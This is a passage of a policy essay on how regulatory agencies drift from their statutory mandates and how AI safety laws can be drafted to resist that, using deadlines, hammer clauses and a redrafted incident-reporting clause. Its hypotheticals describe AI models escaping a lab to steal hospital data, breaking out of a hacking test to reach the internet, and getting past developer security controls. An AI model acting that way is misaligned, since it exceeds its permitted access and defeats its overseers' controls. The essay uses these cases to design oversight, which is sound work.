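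John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, argued his own case against the rule. The FAA replied that an older law already required owners to register all "aircraft", so it was only ending its practice of not enforcing that law against hobbyists. It also pointed out that the 2012 Act aimed to improve aviation safety. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017). Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the opinion that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." The court found that the FAA had created new duties and penalties for people who had none before, and that a general aim could not override a specific ban.

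Taylor lost his other challenge, to flight restrictions around Washington, because he filed it more than two months after the 60-day deadline. The judges never decided whether those restrictions also broke the ban. Short deadlines like this give agencies and the public certainty, but they can leave an unlawful rule in place because nobody noticed it in time.

Congress restored the registration rule in December 2017, less than seven months after the ruling. Rupprecht Law, whose founder took part in the litigation, quotes the new provision, which put the rules back into effect on the day it became law. Congress repealed the 2012 ban in 2018.

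The FAA had clearly departed from its mandate, though it had correctly judged that legislators would want registration once drones were common. The court was still right to stop the agency because the decision belonged to Congress, and the ruling prompted Congress to make it. Congress acted quickly because it, the president and the agency wanted much the same thing, and because legislators could add the provision to an annual defense bill. When legislators disagree, a court can return a question to them but can't make them settle it. Net neutrality divided the parties, and Congress didn't resolve that dispute during any of the FCC's reversals.

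### How long correction takes

The table shows how long it took for each agency decision to be reversed or rejected. It includes the cases above and several from earlier sections.

| Agency's decision | Main complaint | Who reversed or rejected it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC net neutrality order, April 2024 | Did too much | Appeals court, January 2025 | 8 months |
| FCC ruling on wiretap security, January 2025 | Did too much | New FCC majority, November 2025 | 10 months |
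| FAA drone registration, December 2015 | Did too much | Appeals court, May 2017 | 17 months |
| FDA delay of e-cigarette reviews, August 2017 | Did too little | District court, May 2019 | 21 months |
| FDA guidance on medical software, September 2022 | Did too much | FDA itself, January 2026 | 40 months |
| EPA refusal on greenhouse gases, September 2003 | Did too little | Supreme Court, April 2007 | 43 months |
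| Exemptions for engineered crops, May 2020 | Did too little | District court, December 2024 | About 4½ years |
| Food-labeling exemption, December 2018 | Did too little | Appeals court, 2025 | Nearly 7 years |
| Non-enforcement of the TikTok ban, January 2025 | Did too little | Nobody | Never |

The complaints that an agency did too much took 8 to 40 months to succeed, while those that it did too little took at least 21 months. Nine well-known cases aren't enough for a reliable average, but the rules on standing and inaction would lead one to expect this difference. The table understates some delays. The food-labeling exemption stays in force until January 2028, nine years after the department issued it, and the first limits on cars came more than three years after the ruling on greenhouse gases.

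Frontier models change much faster. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, about one every three months. At that pace, a developer would release five or six models in the time it took to overturn the drone rule, and about 14 in the time it took to reverse the EPA's refusal. A late correction would still help with future models. But if an agency wrongly excused developers from testing before release, a later ruling would come too late for every model released in the meantime, and developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

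Companies can sometimes get relief sooner. The Sixth Circuit paused the net neutrality order on August 1, 2024, a little over three months after the FCC adopted it and before hearing full arguments. A judge can keep things as they are by suspending a new rule, but someone who wants an agency to start enforcing a law needs the judge to order a change, which courts are slower to do.

### Does *Loper Bright* help or hurt AI law?

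Supporters of *Loper Bright* argue that it keeps agencies within the law. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* found that courts accepted agencies' readings of their statutes in 57 percent of the cases it examined from the fourteen months after the decision, compared with about 70 percent under *Chevron*. The center sees this as a large increase in judicial second-guessing. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) accepts the trend but treats it as evidence that judges are correcting agencies that had long exceeded their powers.

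*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013 and found that courts upheld 71 percent. Courts applied Chevron to 77 percent of the interpretations, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when courts did so. Those figures imply that agencies won about 77 percent of the time with deference and 52 percent without it. A 57 percent win rate for agencies after *Loper Bright* is therefore roughly what we would expect if judges simply stopped deferring.

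Others see less change. A Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that agencies' win rates had stayed fairly consistent. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published cases, warns that win rates are hard to use as evidence of deference's effects. For example, agencies that expect tougher judges may write more cautious rules, and could then win as often as before while attempting much less. A lower win rate also can't show whether judges are correcting agencies' mistakes or making their own. Kagan's dissent cites research finding that *Chevron* reduced the influence of judges' politics on their decisions, so ending it may mean that courts, rather than agencies, cause some of the drift from mandates.

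Critics of *Loper Bright* worry most about its effect on new problems. Kagan predicted that courts would now dominate questions such as which rules will "constrain the development of A.I." The law firm McCarter & English argues, however, that *Loper Bright* does little to hinder AI regulation if Congress states clearly which powers it gives an agency. That is probably right about a new statute that tells an agency to define "powerful AI systems" and update the definition as the technology changes. The ruling on mobile broadband is a reason for Congress to state explicitly that the agency should update the definition.

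But Congress has passed few statutes that regulate AI developers, so for now federal agencies mostly have to apply older laws. The critics have the stronger case about those laws. An agency can no longer rely on a court to accept a reasonable extension of a 1934 or 1996 law to a technology Congress never considered. This prevents some abuses, such as using a law to do something its text forbids. It also leaves many gaps open until Congress acts, even when the agency has a sensible way to fill them.

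*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't bind state judges reading state AI laws. California judges already interpret statutes independently, giving an agency's view more or less weight depending on the circumstances. New York judges often defer to agencies on technical matters but not on pure questions of statutory meaning. A New York judge might therefore accept the state AI office's view of whether an escape showed "materially increased" risk, but decide independently what counts as a "deceptive" technique. Either question would most likely reach a judge when a developer contested a penalty, and there would be no penalty to contest if the office read the law so narrowly that developers had nothing to report.

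## How can an AI statute be written so that it is carried out as intended?

Courts can do little about an agency that reads its statute narrowly and then concludes it has nothing to enforce, so legislators have to address that risk before they vote. Two of their drafting tools, which scholars have studied for decades, are deadlines and default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline.

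### Deadlines

Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell published the standard study of statutory deadlines in 2008, using a government list of planned and completed rules from the late 1980s to 2003. Congress set deadlines for about 8 percent of the rulemakings, and agencies met only 27 percent of those deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025), citing the same study, reports that agencies finished 386 days late on average, and 508 days late on significant rules.

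The deadlines still seem to have helped a little. The average rule took 511 days, and rules with a deadline took about 100 days less than comparable rules without one. This difference may overstate the effect, since Congress may set deadlines mostly for rules that agencies would have hurried anyway.

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a later count, was more favorable to agencies. It collected 4,320 deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and estimated that agencies met between 46 and 51 percent of those with usable records, counting temporary rules as well as final ones. Agencies met nearly 80 percent of the deadlines that judges set. Judges can punish disobedience, but some of the difference may come from easier deadlines, because judges tend to hear how long an agency needs before they choose a date.

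American appeals courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. Some hold that a judge must order the agency to act, while the D.C. Circuit weighs the delay against the agency's other work. In one case, the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly missed a 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit refused to order a decision on one company's application, because the order would only have moved that company to the front of the queue. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, objects that this approach lets judges replace Congress's priorities with their own.

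Legislators can avoid some of this argument by writing that a court "shall order" the agency to act once the deadline has passed. They should also write that the agency "shall" make the rule. In a case about overfished herring, judges dismissed a claim of unlawful delay because the statute provided only that the government "may" prepare a plan.

A deadline can also protect a law from a change of power at the next election. *A Race for the Regs* found that Congress sets more rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both it and the presidency, which fits the idea that legislators want the rules finished before they lose power. But rushing has drawbacks, and legislators are poor judges of how long technical work takes. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, called for more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu, and by May 2023 agencies had written 224.

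Wu proposes rewarding agencies that finish rules on time with more lenient judicial review. This could help an AI regulator that is short of engineers. But as Wu recognizes, it would be a mistake with a regulator that wants to weaken the law, because courts would scrutinize its rules less if it finished them on time.

### Hammer clauses

By 1984, many members of Congress had lost patience with the EPA over hazardous waste. Congress passed amendments that set at least 44 deadlines for the agency (Mastrodimos, 2023). For waste burial, it added a hammer clause, which automatically imposes a default rule if the agency misses its deadline. If the EPA did not decide in time how companies could safely bury a given waste, in most cases nobody could bury it. Companies that relied on landfills therefore had a strong reason to want the EPA to finish the rules.

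The EPA published its first treatment standards on November 7, 1986, one day before the first ban was due (EPA 2020). It published the second set on July 8, 1987, the day of the next deadline, according to a table reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance company. It published the last of the five scheduled rules on May 8, 1990, also the day it was due (EPA 1990).

For wastes that the EPA classified as hazardous after 1984, the same law set a six-month deadline but no automatic ban. The agency missed those deadlines, an environmental group sued, and the two sides agreed on a new schedule, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. Because the agency, the law and the subject were the same, the threat of an automatic ban probably explains much of the difference. The threat did not guarantee good rules, though. A court later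 found that part of the rule issued on the day of the 1990 deadline did not require enough treatment.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 used a gentler hammer. If the FDA did not finish its rules on food labels within two years, the rules it had proposed would become final. The FDA missed the deadline of November 8, 1992, and the proposals took effect as law. Two months later, the agency replaced them with rules based on more than 40,000 public comments. In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA blamed the delay on circumstances outside its control but concluded that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose". Finishing such a large task two months late was good by the standards of the time.

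Magill's *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (1995) found that the hammer, which would turn the FDA's proposed rules into law if the agency missed its deadline, pushed the FDA to settle the main issues and strengthened its position against food companies and other parts of the executive branch. The study also found that the FDA neglected other duties and had too little time for some scientific questions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA wanted to reform food labels, but an agency that opposed its mandate could publish a weak proposal, miss the deadline on purpose and let that proposal become law. If legislators distrust the agency, they have to write the default rules themselves.

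Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that a strict default also discourages lawsuits, and compares two parts of Dodd-Frank. For mortgages, Congress set a strict requirement that lenders check whether borrowers could repay, which would take effect automatically unless the new consumer finance agency issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent in data, the agency loosened the fee limits for small loans without dropping them, and nobody sued.

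Congress required only that the fees banks charge shops on debit card payments be "reasonable and proportional" to cost. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Shops sued for a lower cap and lost, but in 2025 a judge in North Dakota struck the rule down in a second case. If that ruling survives appeal, the banks may have no cap at all. If the statute had set a default cap of 10 cents, they would instead face a stricter cap than the Federal Reserve's.

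The comparison gives the theory some support, but mortgage lenders may have been unable to fight because they had just helped to cause a financial crisis. The debit card case also suggests a limit to the theory. The shops that sued wanted a *stricter* rule, and a 10-cent default would have given them even more reason to attack a 21-cent cap. A strict default may therefore change who sues more than it reduces the number of lawsuits.

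In the imaginary testing law, a hammer might bar the release of any powerful system until the agency published a testing standard. Developers would then press the agency to finish the standard. But Sylvester points out that a default has to be unpleasant enough to make the agency act, yet tolerable to the legislature if the agency doesn't. The EU AI Act's fixed start date for high-risk duties worked much like a hammer until legislators postponed it. Companies that expect another postponement will put their effort into getting one.

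### Letting outsiders check

A statute can give people outside the agency a right to sue. Under the US Endangered Species Act, anyone can petition for the protection of a species, and the Fish and Wildlife Service has to respond by a deadline. One group, WildEarth Guardians, sued over missed deadlines so often that the service agreed to a work plan with it. Atherley regards this as a success because an outside group did the monitoring for Congress. But litigants then partly choose the agency's priorities. Sylvester describes a case in which a court had ordered the EPA to finish more than 30 overdue rules. A year later, other plaintiffs asked the court to order nine more, which the EPA couldn't write because it was still working on the first set.

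In AI law, a right to sue would probably be most useful if it belonged to the victims of an incident. A company can show a concrete injury if a model has broken into its servers, while most members of the public cannot. If the state AI laws let such a company sue a developer that failed to report the break-in, they could be enforced even if the attorney general decided not to act.

Requiring publication takes fewer resources, and bad publicity did prompt some federal agencies to post their missing AI inventories. Many of the later entries had gaps, so a statute should list what each entry must contain and require a reason for every blank. It could also require the regulator to publish its interpretations of the law. If a state office decides that a certain kind of escape need not be reported, it could publish that decision without naming the company or describing the method. Outsiders could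 then see whether the office was reading the law narrowly, even if the reports stayed secret.

An audit of the regulator exposed New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-software law. An AI law could require a similar audit of its regulator every two years, with access to the confidential reports. For company audits, the law should require the auditor to examine incidents that the company chose not to report.

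Even a well-drafted statute helps little if the regulator can't carry it out. New York's AI office is funded by fees from developers, which should protect it from budget cuts by its opponents better than a yearly grant would, but relying on a few companies for money could make it reluctant to upset them. Legislators can also require a minimum number of technical staff. This guards against unpublicized staff cuts but doesn't ensure competence, and if the pay scale is rigid, the posts may go to people who couldn't get jobs at the companies they inspect.

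### Precise or flexible?

Precise text is the most direct defense against drift. The challenge to the food-labeling exemption succeeded because of the word "contains", and would have been much harder to win under a law on "significantly modified" food. Precision also leaves decisions to legislators, whom voters can remove, and lets companies know what to do before any agency has written a rule. Congress wrote very precise amendments to the waste law, RCRA, in 1984. The article *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* describes many of the provisions as nearly indistinguishable from the regulations they called for.

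Precise text becomes outdated, and thresholds based on computing power may do so quickly. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the weakest model that the law originally covered with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not apply. A developer could also stay under the threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by using less computing power in training and more when the model answers questions. If chips become cheap enough, the threshold may also become too broad, covering hundreds of companies with models that nobody considers dangerous.

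A statute's concepts can also go out of date. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU AI Act suits agents poorly because legislators wrote it before agents were in wide use. The Act is based on the assumptions that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. Both assumptions are less reliable for an agent that chooses its own tools and adapts as it works, and changing a number in the Act would not fix that.

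A flexible statute deals with these problems by letting the agency redefine the statute's terms. An agency can act in months where a divided legislature may need years, and it can learn from the first incidents. But the power to lower a threshold to cover a dangerous new model usually also lets the agency raise it to exempt a favored company. Since *Loper Bright*, American legislators also have to grant this power explicitly, including the power to revise a definition as technology changes.

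A statute can take a middle course by setting a default that the agency may change only if it publishes its reasons. Dodd-Frank's mortgage provisions worked roughly this way, and so does the EU AI Act's computing threshold.

The details of such a clause matter because they can make one decision easier than another. Britain's Online Safety Act made it easier for the minister to accept Ofcom's narrow advice than to reject it. An AI law could instead make it easy to extend coverage and hard to reduce it. For example, the agency could add a type of model by ordinary rule, but would need evidence that a type was safe before removing it. Companies would fairly complain that this favors regulation. Legislators who worry more about excessive rules could make coverage easier to reduce than to extend, but they should choose the direction deliberately.

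A default also fails if the agency can offer an easier alternative. In 2009 Congress required credit card late fees to be reasonable and proportional, and let regulators set an amount that would be presumed to comply. The Federal Reserve chose $25 for a first late payment. Lipton reports that every card company now seems to base its fees on the presumed amount, which suggests that this amount allows higher fees than the standard Congress wrote. When regulators tried to lower the presumed amount to $8 in 2024, a court in Texas blocked them.

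Expiry dates can limit that kind of damage if they apply to the agency's exemptions rather than to the whole statute. If the agency neglects to renew an exemption, the original duty comes back. An expiry date on the whole statute forces legislators to look at it again, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. The US ban on assault weapons ended that way in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it.

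For most AI safety duties, the best choice seems to be a default that is hard to weaken, with exemptions that expire. A determined agency can still find reasons to weaken it, but a judge can test those reasons against the evidence, and the public can at least see whether the agency has tightened or loosened the rule.

### Redrafting a vague clause

A hypothetical AI statute might say, "Developers shall promptly report serious AI incidents." Most legislators could vote for this clause, but an unwilling agency could make it nearly worthless without contradicting its text.

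It could start with "serious" and define it as causing death or lasting injury. A model that escaped from a laboratory and stole data from a hospital would then fall outside the law. Next, it could decide that a report is prompt if it arrives within 30 days of the end of the developer's investigation, and leave developers to decide when an investigation ends. Or it could leave both words alone and announce that reporting will begin once it has designed a secure form, which it never finishes. A version that closes these routes might read:

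> (1) A developer shall report an AI incident within 72 hours after any of its employees or contractors first learns the facts that make it an incident, even if the developer is still investigating.
>
> (2) An AI incident is an event in which a model contributes to death or serious injury, enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or gets past a security control that its developer placed on it. An event counts whether or not it causes harm. Getting past a control in a test of that control does not count if the model stays inside the test environment.
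>
> (3) The agency may add kinds of incident by rule. It may exempt a kind only by rule, after public comment, and only if it publishes evidence that reports of that kind do not help prevent harm. Each exemption ends after two years.
>
> (4) These duties begin on January 1, 2028. Until the agency publishes a form, developers shall send a written description to the agency and the attorney general.

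Paragraph 1 replaces "promptly" with a deadline that runs from when someone learns the facts, so a slow legal review can't postpone it. Paragraphs 2 and 3 preserve the intended meaning of "serious", mostly by avoiding the word. Paragraph 4 is a small hammer provision, because the agency can no longer cause a delay by failing to design a form.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday an engineer finds that a model got out of a hacking test and reached the internet, where it did nothing. The agency could decide under the original clause that no report was due, but the new clause requires the developer to report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The exception for tests doesn't apply, because the model left the test environment.

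Under the redraft, some reports will arrive before anyone understands what happened, and the agency will have to read many trivial ones. Lawyers will also shift to arguing over what counts as a "security control". A firewall clearly does, but a written instruction telling the model not to open certain files may not. The legislature could leave the term to the agency or define it in the statute, though a statutory definition might leave out the controls developers use in five years. No wording can make the agency read the reports or penalize a company that sends none, so the law also needs the outside checks described above.

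### Can AI compare rules with statutes?

Yackee and Yackee (2016) observed that researchers had paid "virtually no empirical attention" to whether agencies do what Congress tells them. One obstacle is the labor. Lawrence and colleagues spent two months searching for evidence on just 45 instructions. A language model could list every instruction in a statute, find the matching rule and flag each condition the agency added or dropped. Researchers could repeat this for thousands of laws, which might produce an estimate of how often agencies depart from their mandates.

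Caputo proposes giving AI tools to courts, Congress and the public so that they can question a long technical record without having the agency's expertise. Agencies that use AI themselves would have to keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He would also require new procedures when a software update amounts to a change in the rule. For example, an AI office might use software to sort incident reports. If a new version dismisses half of the reports that the old one would have passed to an investigator, the office has narrowed the law in practice, even if nobody there decided to.

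Comparing a rule's text with its statute works best where the legislature was specific. A model given the food-labeling law and the 2018 rule should easily identify "not detectable" as a condition Congress didn't write. If asked whether broadband had replaced "a substantial portion" of telephone service, it could argue well for either side, and its answer might depend on the wording of the question. Comparing texts also can't reveal that an agency has stopped enforcing a sound rule.

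In January 2026 ProPublica reported that officials at the US Department of Transportation wanted Google's Gemini to do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel reportedly said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that the rules need only be "good enough" because "we're flooding the zone". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, objects that language models make factual errors and tend to reinforce the assumptions in their instructions. He also argues that an agency has a legal duty to weigh the evidence and answer public comments, and that proofreading a machine's draft may not fulfill it. No court had tested that argument when he wrote.

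The objection about factual errors is getting weaker as models improve. The objection about assumptions matters more for drift, because an official who asks for the best legal case for a narrow reading will get a fluent one, however good the model is. An agency that runs its own comparison with the statute can likewise keep rewording the question until the software finds no conflict. Legislators who want to rely on these tools should have someone outside the agency run them, and publish the instructions along with the results.
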